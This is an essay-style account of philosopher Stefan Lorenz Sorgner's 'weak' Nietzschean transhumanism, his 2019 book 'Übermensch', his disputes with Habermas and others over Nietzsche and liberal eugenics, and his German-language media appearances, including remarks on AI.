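# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's book "Übermensch" and his part in German-language debate on technology

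## Sorgner, transhumanism and the German dispute over the Übermensch

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (born 1973) is a German philosopher who teaches at John Cabot University in Rome. He works mainly on Friedrich Nietzsche, the ethics of new technologies, and the link he sees between them. He defends transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend their present limits and so raise their chances of a good life, and he bases much of his defence on Nietzsche. Some leading transhumanists prefer not to invoke Nietzsche, and in Germany the combination recalls Nazi eugenics. Sorgner still used Nietzsche's most notorious word as the title of "Übermensch", a short book for general readers published in 2019, and he has also argued his case in the German-language press.

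Sorgner studied in London and Durham and took his doctorate at Jena, where Wolfgang Welsch and the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo supervised him. His early monograph "Metaphysics without Truth" is about consistency in Nietzsche's thought. "Menschenwürde nach Nietzsche" (2010), a history of the concept of human dignity, argues that the prevailing ideas of dignity are products of history and should not bind everyone as moral standards. This was bound to provoke debate in Germany, where the constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Nietzsche Forum in Munich held a symposium on the book in 2012, and a volume of replies by theologians, philosophers and ethicists followed in 2014. Sorgner turned to technology in "Transhumanismus" (2016) and "Schöner neuer Mensch" (2018, roughly "Brave New Human"). He is the founding editor of the Journal of Posthuman Studies, which Penn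 State University Press has published since 2017.

### A "weak" transhumanism

Transhumanists want enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities, as opposed to therapy, which restores health. Their usual aims include longer lives, higher intelligence and better control of mood. A being whose capacities go far beyond ours would be "posthuman".

Critical posthumanism is a separate current in philosophy that rejects the sharp division between immaterial mind and material body, and between humans and other beings. The Viennese philosopher Mona Singer (2020), in *Was vom Transhumanismus übrigbleibt*, treats it and transhumanism as opponents. On her account, transhumanists want to continue humanism with better tools, while posthumanists such as Donna Haraway and Bruno Latour object to humanism itself because it puts the human being at the centre of everything.

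Sorgner takes his picture of the human being from posthumanism and his programme from transhumanism. He holds that reason is a product of evolution, useful for getting by in the world, and that it gives humans no separate rank in nature. This fits with transhumanism in one respect, because if there is no fixed human essence, enhancement cannot violate it. But anyone who denies humans a special rank also needs to explain why a cleverer human would be an improvement, and by whose standard. Sorgner leaves that judgement to the individual, which is a large part of what he means by calling his transhumanism weak.

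He explained the label in *New Transhumanism Book by Stefan L. Sorgner To Be Printed* (2016), a short notice for his book of that year. He uses "weak" in two senses, the first being that he stresses "procreative autonomy" over "procreative beneficence", the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the best child they can have. Under procreative autonomy, parents may choose enhancement but are not obliged to. Sorgner (2010) discusses a case that shows the difference in *Beyond Humanism*. A deaf lesbian couple picked a deaf sperm donor because they wanted a deaf child. On most readings of Savulescu's principle, they chose wrongly. Sorgner sees nothing wrong with their choice because they harmed nobody and acted on an idea of the good life that a whole community shares. He thinks the state has no right to overrule them.

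The second meaning comes from Vattimo's *pensiero debole*, or "weak thought", a philosophy that claims no ultimate foundations. Sorgner calls his own version alethic nihilism, the view that every judgement is an interpretation and none can be shown to be the final truth. He thinks this has political benefits. Someone who wants to forbid same-sex marriage as "unnatural" claims to know how the world really is. Without that claim, they have to argue from consequences like everybody else. For the same reason, Sorgner makes negative freedom, or freedom from interference by others, his central political norm.

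One objection is that the preference for negative freedom must then be an interpretation too, and Sorgner accepts this. He defends liberal democracy on its record, arguing that it has worked fairly well and that states with stronger notions of the common good have tended towards cruelty. The argument is reasonable, but it will not persuade a critic who reads the record differently. Sorgner is also less libertarian than the slogan suggests, since he would let equality override negative freedom if enhancement threatened to split society into two genetic classes.

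Another passage of the 2010 article fits the label less well. Most countries legally require parents to educate their children. Sorgner holds that genetic enhancement is like education in the relevant respects, and he infers that parents can also have a duty to enhance their children. He only hints at this, and a moral duty need not become a legal one. Still, this position is much closer to Savulescu's than "parents may, but need not" is.

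### May transhumanists claim the Übermensch?

Nietzsche introduces the Übermensch in "Thus Spoke Zarathustra", where his prophet tells a crowd that man is something to be overcome. Zarathustra calls the Übermensch the meaning of the earth and describes humans as a rope stretched between the animal and the Übermensch. Nietzsche never says exactly what the Übermensch would be like. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, Sorgner (2009) reads him as claiming that all living things strive for power, in a very wide sense that includes the power to interpret the world and to create. A few "higher humans", with Goethe as the best example, combine natural gifts with relentless work on themselves. They cannot pass their achievements on to their children. But once there are enough of them, and other conditions that Nietzsche leaves vague are met, an evolutionary step produces a new species.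 For people who no longer believe in an afterlife, the prospect of being an ancestor of that species can give life meaning.

The dispute began with a paragraph in Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Bostrom denied that Nietzsche had been a major inspiration for transhumanism, though he granted that one might expect it. He wrote that Nietzsche had in mind personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not technology. Bostrom acknowledged "some surface-level similarities", but thought that transhumanists, with their concern for individual liberty and the welfare of all sentient beings, had at least as much in common with the English utilitarian John Stuart Mill.

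Sorgner answered that the similarities are fundamental. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both regard human nature as unfinished, hold that values change, respect science, and admire the many-sided personality who keeps working on himself. But Sorgner conceded that the Übermensch does not match Bostrom's posthuman, who could be you or me after enough technological improvement and could still count as human. Nietzsche thought that every species has strict limits, so his Übermensch has to be a new species. Sorgner therefore concluded that the Übermensch resembles the posthuman of an earlier transhumanist, F. M. Esfandiary. He also criticized his fellow transhumanists for not explaining, as Nietzsche had, why anyone should want posthumans.

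The Journal of Evolution and Technology, which had printed the article, then invited responses. Its editor, Russell Blackford (2010), pointed out in *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms* that Sorgner had left open whether Nietzsche had actually influenced any transhumanist. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, Max More (2010) reported that Nietzsche had shaped his own thinking. More had introduced the word "transhumanism" for his philosophy in 1990, unaware that the biologist Julian Huxley had used it before him. He acknowledged that he had borrowed selectively from Nietzsche, and he rejected eternal recurrence, the idea that everything happens again and again exactly as before, as bizarre and hostile to progress. He concluded that a utilitarian and a Nietzschean transhumanism are both possible and that neither is the true one.

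Michael Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sided with Bostrom. Hauskeller argued that transhumanists want to make the world better, but Nietzsche called Mill a blockhead for wanting that and said that improving humanity was the last thing he would promise. Transhumanists accept the usual list of good things, such as health, happiness and long life. Nietzsche wanted to reject that list, and named the ruthless Cesare Borgia as a kind of Übermensch. Many transhumanists hope to postpone death indefinitely, whereas Nietzsche thought that most people die too late. For Hauskeller, the Übermensch is a rare individual strong enough to accept reality as it is, including suffering, and to want it all again, rather than a future species. Hibbard, in *Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal. Whereas posthumans will be real*, objected instead that the Übermensch is a limit nobody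 can reach, while posthumans are the next stage of progress.

Sorgner's strongest argument in his 2010 reply was about evolution. Nietzsche's notebooks contain attempts at an evolutionary theory, and he objected to Darwin because he thought organisms are driven by power rather than survival. On immortality, Sorgner argued that Nietzsche was attacking the Christian afterlife, and that most transhumanists want only a longer life. On politics, he conceded that Nietzsche's vision leads to a society in which a small class creates culture and everyone else does the chores, which he did not find appealing.

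Sorgner's argument is weakest on technology. Nietzsche says almost nothing about it as a means to the Übermensch, so Sorgner has to infer his view. He reasons that Nietzsche wanted education to bring about the Übermensch, that education and genetic enhancement have the same structure, and that Nietzsche would therefore probably have welcomed genetic enhancement. But the claim that the two share a structure is Sorgner's own, and people often favour one thing while rejecting another that resembles it. Mark Horvath and Adam Lovász (2025), in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, similarly object to reading content into Nietzsche's silence, though they admit that his passages on breeding, and on ending the rule of chance in human history, are hard to read without thinking of eugenics. Their main objection is that Sorgner neglects *amor fati*, the love of fate, which they consider Nietzsche's central idea.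 A person who affirms everything that happens has little reason to engineer suffering away. This is a strong objection to transhumanists who promise an end to suffering, but a weaker one to those who mainly want new powers, since Nietzsche also praised self-overcoming.

So the safest position seems to be More's, that transhumanists can take ideas from Nietzsche, as some have, but cannot claim him as one of their own. Whether they can claim him hardly matters to the ethics of enhancement, but the public reception of a German book called "Übermensch" may well depend on it.

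### Why the subject is so sensitive in Germany

The Nazi state forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people it considered hereditarily unfit, and it murdered disabled patients. Many educated people still associate Nietzsche with that regime. Sorgner thinks the association absurd, since Nietzsche despised antisemites and wanted a united Europe. But he suspects that it was Bostrom's real reason for keeping his distance from Nietzsche, and he calls the precaution reasonable. Sorgner himself is less cautious in keeping the word "eugenics", of which he distinguishes three kinds: state eugenics, which he calls morally despicable; liberal eugenics, in which parents decide; and autonomous eugenics, in which adults decide about themselves.

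Such language had quickly caused trouble for the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk in 1999. That July he gave a lecture at Schloss Elmau in Bavaria, "Regeln für den Menschenpark" ("Rules for the Human Zoo"), framed as a reply to Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism". According to the weekly Jungle World, he wanted philosophers to draw up a code for "anthropotechnics", and said that humans should in future select as well as be selected. He also played on the words *Lektionen* (lessons) and *Selektionen* (selections). Germans use the second word for the sorting of prisoners at Auschwitz.

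Christian Thies (1999) described what happened next in *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte*, a lecture given that December. Sloterdijk had delivered the same text in Basel some years earlier without scandal. This time two newspapers reported that something monstrous had occurred, and at the start of September Der Spiegel and Die Zeit ran long articles attributing fascist ideas to him. On 9 September he responded in Die Zeit with two open letters, one to Jürgen Habermas, the country's most influential philosopher, whom he accused of orchestrating the attacks. For a while the Frankfurter Allgemeine printed an article on the affair every day. Habermas replied with a letter that quoted a Nazi marching song, which Thies thought intolerable. Thies also remarked that Germans write about abortion, euthanasia and gene technology far more dramatically than people in other Western countries, and that they usually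 raise the suspicion of fascism. On the philosophy, he cited Ernst Tugendhat's verdict that Sloterdijk had nothing to offer on genetics.

In 2001 Habermas published "Die Zukunft der menschlichen Natur", in English *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). According to Leon-Philip Schäfer's *An ambiguity in Habermas's argument against liberal eugenics* (2019), Habermas argues against a society in which parents are free to alter their children's genes before birth.

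1. Until now, nobody has decided a child's genetic make-up. Chance has, and chance has no intentions.
2. If parents choose the genes, the child grows up with another person's plan built into its body, and may feel pushed in a direction that someone else picked.
3. A child can resist its upbringing and later revise the results. It cannot argue with its genes or take them back.
4. The child may therefore be unable to see itself as the sole author of its own life. Nor does it stand on an equal footing with its designers, because they made a choice about it that it can never return.
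5. Liberal morality presupposes that people regard one another as free and equal. A practice that damages this self-understanding damages the basis of that morality.

Habermas is the bioconservative Sorgner argues against most often. Bioconservatives hold that technical changes to human nature should be refused or tightly limited. Habermas does not reject every intervention in the genome, however, and he treats the prevention of severe disease separately.

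Sorgner disputes both parts of the third step. He argues that genetic traits can sometimes be changed later. A child selected for deafness may be able to get an implant, and in 2007 surgeons in London used gene therapy to modestly improve the sight of a young man with an inherited eye disease. He also argues that education can be permanent. Aristotle thought that a settled character could not be undone, childhood trauma can last a lifetime, and hardly anyone unlearns a mother tongue. The point about education is convincing. The point about genetic traits is weaker, because an implant leaves the genes unchanged and the London patient's doctors were treating a disease, not reversing a parent's genetic choice.

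The second step holds even if the third fails. Bostrom says, with Sorgner's approval, that "genetic roulette" has no special merit, since loving parents will usually choose better than chance. This addresses how well the child turns out, but Habermas was asking how the child relates to the people who chose, and a child with excellent genes could still resent having been somebody's project. Sorgner could best reply that parents have always had projects for their children, and that children mostly come to direct their own lives anyway. Whether they would still do so if the project were in their genes is partly a psychological question, and neither Sorgner nor Habermas had evidence from people designed in this way.

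In the same book, Habermas also dismissed the transhumanists as a handful of freaked-out intellectuals and linked them to Nietzschean breeding fantasies. Sorgner objected, with some justice, that they support liberal democracy and that Habermas was winning readers over by associating transhumanists with the Nazis. Sorgner then used much the same tactic by calling this "a fascist type of rhetoric".

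## The argument of the 2019 book "Übermensch"

Schwabe, a Basel publisher, released Sorgner's "Übermensch" on 1 March 2019. The book has 108 pages and twelve chapters, so a topic like overpopulation gets about nine pages. The book is subtitled as a plea for a Nietzschean transhumanism, but Nietzsche becomes central only in the last two chapters. Before that, Sorgner writes mostly about ageing, the good life, the internet and the pace of modern life.

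Yunus Tuncel's review, also titled *Übermensch*, gives the fullest account of the book's contents. Tuncel, a Nietzsche scholar at the New School in New York, summarises every chapter and recommends the book highly, with some reservations. In *Humanismus, Post- und Trans-* (2025), Stefan Herbrechter quotes a few phrases from Sorgner's last chapter. He is a critical posthumanist with little sympathy for transhumanism.

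### Longer health, but not immortality

In Tuncel's summary, Sorgner begins by asking whose life could outlast the universe. Presumably nobody's could, so humans are in all likelihood mortal, and transhumanists who promise immortality are offering a utopia. He distrusts such promises because clergy and political leaders have often put them to dangerous use. The point about the universe is correct but doesn't settle much, because someone who hoped to live for ten thousand years could accept it. It matters more that Sorgner's aim is well-being. He wants a longer health span, meaning more years in good health, rather than a longer life as such.

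Sorgner takes his account of ageing from Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who regards ageing as a disease. De Grey divides it into seven processes, some of which explain illnesses of old age such as cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and he thinks that treating ageing would extend human life. Sorgner adds that average life expectancy in Europe has doubled in 150 years. Much of that gain came from fewer children dying of infections, not from slower ageing, so it supports him less than it seems to. He also points to newer research in which scientists experiment with human-animal hybrids in the hope of giving people the regenerative abilities of some animals, repair defective genes with the editing tool CRISPR, and search large collections of genetic data for genes that prolong life.

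The fourth chapter is largely an attack on Habermas. Sorgner finds a double standard in how Habermas applies the Kantian rule that nobody may use a human being merely as a means. As in Catholic teaching, he says, a fertilised egg can count as a person while an adult chimpanzee counts as a thing. This is a fair complaint about moral status, but it does not address Habermas's main argument, which concerned an adult who has grown up knowing that somebody else chose their genes.

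Sorgner also rejects Habermas's firm distinction between therapy and enhancement. One can define illness by function, as the body's failure to work as it should, or subjectively, by what the individual needs and wants. The subjective definition suits Sorgner's pluralism and makes the distinction much less sharp. Ageing supports his case, since stiff joints may be normal at eighty, but the person who has them can reasonably want to be rid of them. Still, although vaccination is hard to classify, giving a child perfect pitch is clearly enhancement. The subjective definition also only works for someone who can say what they need and want, which the embryos Habermas was writing about cannot do.

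If people live longer, there will be more of them. According to Tuncel, Sorgner thinks this is no reason to stop anyone from living a long life, and he warns against sacrificing individual happiness to the common good. He mentions the scientist in Dan Brown's thriller "Inferno" who tackles overpopulation with a virus, then defends freedom as an achievement. To cope with a larger population, he suggests education, new ways of producing goods, and living space on water and, eventually, on Mars.

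Sorgner later gave a better answer in *Entering the Intellectual Discourses on "On Transhumanism"*, his replies to critics of the English edition of his 2016 book. Drawing on the economist Max Roser, he argues that people have fewer children as health care, hygiene and education improve, and he therefore expects that the twelve-billionth person will never be born. This is a good reply about births, but longer lives also increase the population by postponing deaths. If the number of births per year stays constant and people live 50 percent longer, the population eventually becomes 50 percent larger. Births would have to fall enough to offset this increase, and Sorgner does not calculate by how much.

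In the same replies he argues that individuals have no necessary duty to care about future people, because nobody can harm a person who does not exist. He leaves the matter to states, which need citizens to continue. But the people of 2080 will exist when today's emissions affect them, so it is odd to say that we cannot harm them now.

### The good life and its limits

Sorgner thinks that Nietzsche and the transhumanists both admire a many-sided personality, which reappears in the book as the Renaissance genius. Tuncel lists its qualities as physical and mental health, very high intelligence, a strong memory and a capacity for empathy. Sorgner thinks these qualities could matter to anyone's good life, but he denies that they are universally valid. Because people's needs and wants differ so much, he speaks of a "radical plurality" of human perfection, in which the genius is one ideal among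 many.

Both views are hard to hold together. If a good memory helps with nearly every plan of life, parents have a reason to want it for their children whatever the children come to value, and the plurality is less radical than it sounds. The same is true of health. In *Sorgner on Freedom, Violence, and Privacy*, an essay on Sorgner's 2022 book "We Have Always Been Cyborgs", Blackford observes that a longer health span is the closest Sorgner comes to recognising an all-purpose benefit, though Sorgner would not call it objectively good.

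For Sorgner, negative freedom means that people may pursue their own good as long as they do not harm others. He develops the politics of this idea in a chapter on Silicon Valley and Burning Man, the yearly festival in the Nevada desert. In that chapter, he calls for a new order that includes everybody and tolerates every way of living. He also discusses solidarity, equality and the economic conditions of freedom. In his later replies, he writes that a person without any money cannot be free, and that a state concerned only with freedom undermines it.

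Much then depends on what counts as harm. Blackford recalls Isaiah Berlin's point that we cannot work out from the concept of negative freedom how much of it people should have. In 2022 Sorgner discussed extreme cases, including people who want a surgeon to remove a healthy leg or who want to eat parts of their own bodies, and argued that calling such wishes insane is paternalistic and even violent. Blackford replies that most people would regard losing a healthy leg as harm, and that the person's competence to decide is at least in doubt. He seems to be right, because a rule against interfering with competent adults gives no way to determine which adults are competent.

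Children are an even harder case because their parents decide for them. According to Tuncel, Sorgner asks in the book which interventions the children would accept once they have grown up. This is a sensible test, and it is surprisingly close to the view of Habermas, who allows genetic therapy because one can presume that the future person would agree to it. The two men differ less over the principle than over which interventions it permits. Sorgner's examples of perfection suggest that he would allow interventions to improve intelligence and memory as well as to prevent disease. However, an intervention may also shape the adult who later judges it. For example, someone whose parents selected them for a calm temperament may approve of that choice partly because they are calm.

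### The internet as a panopticon

Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon in the eighteenth century as a prison in which a guard could see into every cell while the prisoners could not tell whether he was looking. Michel Foucault later made it his model of modern discipline, because people who might be watched at any moment begin to police themselves. Sorgner applies the idea to the internet, except that everybody there can be guard and prisoner at once. Others can find out where we are, the state of our bodies and what goes on in our minds.

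Sorgner says that we cannot undo the internet and do not want to, so he looks for ways to limit the damage. He proposes anonymity and "chaos" on the net. For anonymity he recommends Tor, software that passes a user's traffic through several computers in turn to make it harder to trace. By chaos he presumably means data too disordered to yield a reliable profile of anyone. Neither does much to protect ordinary users. Tor can hide where a connection comes from, but it does not help people who post under their own names. Sorgner's other safeguard is a state that respects negative freedom and does not persecute people arbitrarily, which makes what others know about us less dangerous.

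By 2022 Sorgner relied almost entirely on the political safeguard and had come to favour comprehensive data collection by the state. He now argued that people value privacy because they fear sanctions for things like taking drugs or having several partners, and that they will have less to hide if society stops punishing harmless behaviour. Blackford objects, with the legal scholar Daniel Solove, that exposure can hurt people who have done nothing that anyone would call wrong. Others may shun them for a suicide attempt, a mental disorder or an inability to read. Sorgner does want tolerance to become a social and cultural norm as well as a legal one, but his 2019 advice was more prudent on this point, because manners take generations to change and the data are available now.

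Tuncel's own objection is that Sorgner borrows Foucault's prison without following Foucault's critique to the end. In free societies, too, schools, clinics and workplaces train people to be normal, often in the name of freedom. This complicates a defence of enhancement based on individual choice. Suppose everyone in an office takes a drug to concentrate better. Nobody has forced them, so their negative freedom is intact, but it would be strange to say that each had simply followed an idea of the good life.

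Sorgner has not answered Tuncel directly, but his replies to other critics contain part of an answer. He recommends truthfulness as a virtue, by which he means learning to tell one's more central drives from those that advertising or fashion has produced. His example is turning down a better-paid and more prestigious job because its climate or pace would not suit one. This is good advice for people who can afford to take it. It is an incomplete reply to Foucault, because Foucault doubted that any drives are free of society's influence, and Sorgner himself denies that there is a real, unchanging self underneath.

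### Deceleration through acceleration

Sorgner has little patience with complaints about technological progress, though many people find modern life monotonous and stressful. He reminds readers how they have benefited from refrigerators, mobile phones and longer lives. According to Tuncel, the only serious drawback Sorgner mentions is that automation will put people out of work.

He suggests more technology as the remedy. A tea ceremony in Taiwan led him to think about mindfulness and about how much mind and reason depend on the body, food and climate, as Nietzsche also thought they did. At the end of that chapter he makes three proposals: drugs that deepen mindfulness, enhancement technologies that let people achieve more, and more automation, with AI taking over complex areas of human activity. He thinks speeding up in these ways could lead us to a slower life.

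Sorgner seems to reason that machines and more capable people would finish the work sooner and leave more free time. But when tools let people work faster, employers can ask for more work instead of granting more leisure, and if everyone enhances their performance, nobody gains an advantage. People who lose their jobs to machines do have more free time, but this is hardly deceleration in Sorgner's sense. His plan therefore needs some way of sharing the gains, such as shorter hours or an income that does not depend on employment. His remarks elsewhere on equality and solidarity suggest that he would not object to such a measure, but his three proposals do not include one.

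The third proposal is also much bigger now than it was in 2019. In his replies to critics from early 2022, Sorgner still described existing AI as excellent at single tasks such as playing Go, and thought that strong AI was far away. General-purpose models now write software and prove mathematical theorems, so the use of AI in complex work and the threat to jobs are no longer speculative.

Tuncel complains that only a small part of the world's population shares in the long lives and other benefits that Sorgner praises. When the Nigerian writer Leo Igwe later pointed out that transhumanists mostly have Western conditions in mind, Sorgner agreed that many of them had neglected existing suffering. He wrote that poorer countries should get tested medicines at affordable prices. He rejected the charge that supplying them is a form of neo-colonialism, since anyone who wants to cure a disease has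 reason to use a drug that works. This argument is convincing for medicines but less helpful for enhancement, where being first may bring lasting advantages.

### Nihilism as an achievement

Sorgner welcomes nihilism, whereas Nietzsche thought humanity had to overcome it. Sorgner fears that any attempt to overcome it would create a new paternalistic order, in which some people know what is good and impose it on the rest.

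Sorgner distinguishes alethic nihilism, which concerns truth, from ethical nihilism, which concerns morality. Critics usually object that alethic nihilism refutes itself, since the claim that every judgement is an interpretation must itself be an interpretation. Sorgner's defence, as Tuncel gives it, is that an interpretation need not be false. The claim can therefore apply to itself without contradiction, but Sorgner gives up the ability to prove it. The defence works logically, but it gives those who disagree no reason to change their minds.

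As an ethical nihilist, Sorgner calls values and norms "merely human-made fictions" in his replies. This view alone would permit a person to ignore the freedom of others, so he adds negative freedom as a norm to restrain such tendencies. The philosopher Sven Nyholm asked why other values could not also claim general validity if freedom can be a "great achievement" without any metaphysical basis. Sorgner answered that he does not claim general validity for freedom either. When he affirms a norm, he means that it appeals to him and that he tries to make it dominant, which happens when enough people, or enough powerful people, share it. This answer is consistent, but it means that freedom stays dominant only while it has such support.

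Sorgner admits that this is "not fully Nietzschean", and he concedes more in his replies. In "Zarathustra" Nietzsche contrasts the Übermensch with the "last human", a contented creature who wants small pleasures and a long life. Sorgner grants that Nietzsche did not favour extending life, and that the wish for a longer health span belongs to the last human. He wants a liberal state to serve both types. Most people would get more healthy years, and the few with greater ambitions would be free to change themselves as they like. This arrangement is humane, but it means that the first third of "Übermensch" sets out what Nietzsche's last human wants.

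Tuncel raises a related doubt about the means, saying that for Nietzsche people overcome their weaknesses with their inner resources, and not only through technology. Herbrechter quotes the writer Volker Demuth's stronger claim that human beings can no longer improve themselves and can only have themselves improved. Sorgner could answer that he still lists self-mastery among the virtues, and that education also works on people from outside. If a drug produces in an hour the calm that a monk spends years acquiring through mindfulness, the result may be the same, but the person taking it had nothing to overcome. That would be a loss for Nietzsche, who valued the resistance, though not for someone who only wants to be calm.

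### A new species?

In the last chapter Sorgner returns to the quarrel between Sloterdijk and Habermas. He argues that Habermas mistook Sloterdijk for a transhumanist, when Sloterdijk is a bioconservative like Habermas, and that Habermas used the affair to discredit all genetic enhancement. The label is surprising, because Sloterdijk had told his audience that humans should do some selecting in future. It is defensible if one reads the code he called for as a way to keep the technology within narrow limits. It is also convenient, because it separates the transhumanists from the scandal of 1999. Sorgner describes the transhumanists' position as a "radical version of bioliberal thinking", a phrase that Herbrechter quotes.

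The chapter ends with Sorgner's prediction that, if we are lucky and do not die out, we are moving "towards the Übermensch, towards the posthuman". He thus treats the two as the same, which requires the Übermensch to be a new species.

Manuel Knoll, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, disputes this. He agrees with Sorgner on the main question, holding against Bostrom that Nietzsche was a precursor of transhumanism. But he points out that the evolutionary language comes from the fictional Zarathustra, who uses the image of the rope while speaking to a crowd waiting for a tightrope walker and may have chosen it to suit them. When Nietzsche speaks for himself in "The Antichrist", he asks which type of human we ought to breed, not what should replace humanity, because "the human is an endpoint". He adds that the higher type has already appeared many times by luck. In "Ecce Homo" he mocks the "scholarly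 cattle" who suspected him of Darwinism. Knoll concludes that the Übermensch is an outstanding human being, and that outside "Zarathustra" Nietzsche draws no clear distinction between the Übermensch and the "higher human".

Sorgner defended the evolutionary reading in 2010, before Knoll wrote. His defence answers the remark about Darwinism quite well, because Nietzsche could have made that remark while holding an evolutionary theory of his own. Sorgner also held that the image of the rope makes no sense without this reading, and he explained how the new species might arise: education widens the gap between active and passive people until they stand at opposite limits of what a human can be. His defence does not address "The Antichrist", however. If examples of the Übermensch have already lived, the Übermensch cannot be a species that is still to come. When Sorgner replied to Knoll in 2022,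 he discussed the last human but not the question of species.

Knoll concedes that Nietzsche at least toyed with the idea of a higher species in "Zarathustra", and he cites an 1874 essay in which Nietzsche writes of one species passing into a higher one. So Sorgner can appeal to one stage of Nietzsche's thought, but not to the late works. Losing the argument might even help Sorgner. He had held that the Übermensch differs from Bostrom's posthuman because the posthuman can still be human. If Knoll is right, that difference disappears, although Nietzsche's exceptional people did not need technology to come about.

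The other half of the prediction, as Tuncel paraphrases it, is that we will either develop further or die out, and that we need new technologies to develop. Over long enough periods, species do change or disappear. But evolution has no upward direction, and a species can survive by becoming smaller or duller. Calling the survivors higher is a value judgement, and Sorgner himself considers such judgements human fictions. Technology may also cause the extinction it is supposed to prevent. In his 2022 replies, Sorgner warns that genome editing makes it fairly easy to build a virus as infectious as the omicron variant of the coronavirus and as deadly as Ebola.

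## Newspaper, magazine and radio appearances

By the time "Übermensch" came out, Sorgner had been giving interviews to the German-language media for about six years. On 9 May 2013 the weekly Die Zeit published one headlined "Hirnschrittmacher für alle" ("Brain pacemakers for everyone"). A brain pacemaker is an implant that sends electrical pulses into the brain, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease. In healthy people it would be an enhancement rather than a therapy. Sorgner would leave the choice to each person, although the headline suggests a public programme. The Lifeboat Foundation, on whose advisory board he sits, says in its profile *Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner* that the interview summarised the central elements of his philosophy.

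Sorgner appeared at phil.cologne, Cologne's philosophy festival, in 2015 and gave radio and television interviews the next year. *Stefan Sorgner interviewed by Deutschlandradio Kultur* (2016) lists the three questions he answered on the radio that February: what we can know, how we should act, and what we should fight about. It was published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an American think tank that has made him a fellow. In March the television channel ZDFinfo broadcast an interview with him. John Cabot University's *Professor Sorgner Interviewed On German Public Television ZDFinfo* gives the topic as artificial limbs that outperform natural ones, so that many people might want to exchange theirs. They would need a surgeon willing to remove a healthy limb, and Blackford doubted that freedom from interference settles cases of this kind.

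On Friday, 6 January 2017, Sorgner appeared live for an hour on the public radio station WDR 5, his second hour-long live appearance there. IEET (2017) announced that listeners could phone in with questions and that the talk would deal mainly with his 2016 book "Transhumanismus".

### What he told computer scientists about AI

Sorgner's fullest statement on AI from these years is in FIfF-Kommunikation (2016), the journal of a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility. Karsten Wendland, Linda Embacher and Stephan Straub put the same questions, in English, to him and two other transhumanists: James Hughes, the sociologist who runs IEET, and Zoltan Istvan, then the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president.

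The editors began with mind uploading, the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer so that it can live on. They asked whether it would be easier to convert to Buddhism and look forward to reincarnation. Istvan called uploading the "holy grail" of transhumanism and thought some form of it might be possible within twenty years. Hughes replied that neuroscience is eroding the belief in a continuous self, so it is no longer clear what an upload would preserve. Sorgner rejected personal immortality with the argument about the end of the universe that he later repeated in "Übermensch".

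He still defended the word "immortality" as a rhetorical device. He argued that it stirs strong emotions and so draws attention to what technology can plausibly deliver, a much longer health span. Three years later, in "Übermensch", he warned that clergy and politicians have used promises of immortality in dangerous ways. The later view is better because newspaper readers cannot know that a philosopher who promises immortality means more years in good health, and critics can hardly be blamed for taking the promise literally.

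He also told the editors that the belief in an immaterial mind joined to a material body is no longer the most plausible one. He did not connect this to machine consciousness, but if minds are entirely physical, a conscious machine seems possible in principle. It doesn't follow that any existing computer is conscious, or that a copy of someone's brain would be that person.

Sorgner was more curious than alarmed about AI itself. Google's Go program had just beaten the Korean master Lee Sedol, and he wondered whether AI could develop a "moral algorithm" from big data, the world's literature on ethics, and studies of morality from many countries. He was unsure whether its advice would be worth following, but he wanted to see it. His guess about the method was quite good. Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, including writing about ethics, and people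 do ask them for moral advice. But developers also train the models towards values they choose, so the advice is not a neutral summary of what humanity thinks.

It is also hard to see what Sorgner could learn from such an algorithm. As an ethical nihilist, he thinks there are no moral facts for it to find. It could identify which norms most people share, but in much of the world these include the paternalistic norms he wants to abolish.

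Istvan warned against launching a fully independent AI without massive oversight, and Hughes listed runaway general AI among the problems that need governing. Sorgner did not discuss superintelligence. He saw the danger in people, because powerful technologies make human extinction more likely if the wrong people get hold of them. He was reassured by the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that humans have become more moral over history, and by the Flynn effect, the rise in measured intelligence during the twentieth century. He reasoned that if more intelligent people tend to be more moral, most well-educated computer scientists are probably not immoral. That may be true, but it is little reassurance if a few exceptions could cause extinction.

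Sorgner's advice to computer scientists was mostly about data. Kuwait had announced that all residents would have to enter their DNA in a government database. He pointed out that hackers, employers and insurers would like to see such a database, and that people who hand over their genes also reveal a good deal about their siblings. He urged computer scientists to be very reluctant to give any institution the means to build totalitarian or paternalistic structures. But in the same answer he said that research combining many people's genetic data could be of "invaluable importance", not least to parents.

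The editors also asked whether uploading would be a privilege of the rich. Sorgner answered that Google and Facebook succeed because nearly everyone uses their products, and that companies seldom make the most money by selling to a few people. This is true of software, which costs almost nothing to copy, but less true of medical treatment, which needs skilled staff for every patient. He conceded that the rich might be the main beneficiaries, but said that who decides about a technology is a political question, independent of the technology's development. That separation seems too neat, because a company that alone knows how to build something has a large say in how people use it, regardless of the law.

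### The manifesto of 2017 and later opposition

In 2017 the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a leading Swiss daily, published "Wider den Transhumanismus" ("Against Transhumanism"), a manifesto by the academics Georg Franck, Sarah Spiekermann, Peter Hampson, Charles Ess, Johannes Hoff and Mark Coeckelbergh. They adapted the first line of the Communist Manifesto, making transhumanism the spectre haunting Europe and other places. As Singer summarises the text, they warned that the movement's "priests and augurs" had already occupied laboratories, universities, global companies and political institutions. They accused transhumanists of blind faith in science and contempt for the qualities that make us human. They also objected that transhumanism reduces people to "information objects" and relies on an algorithmic idea of reason that cannot do justice to human life.

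Singer is critical of transhumanism, but she thinks the manifesto gets it partly wrong. She argues that the movement has always focused on modifying human bodies rather than on AI or robots, and that it has been a eugenic project from the start, though a liberal one. She also does not think an appeal to what humans fundamentally are can stop anyone, because transhumanists can reply that humans have always transformed themselves, so overcoming biology is part of human nature.

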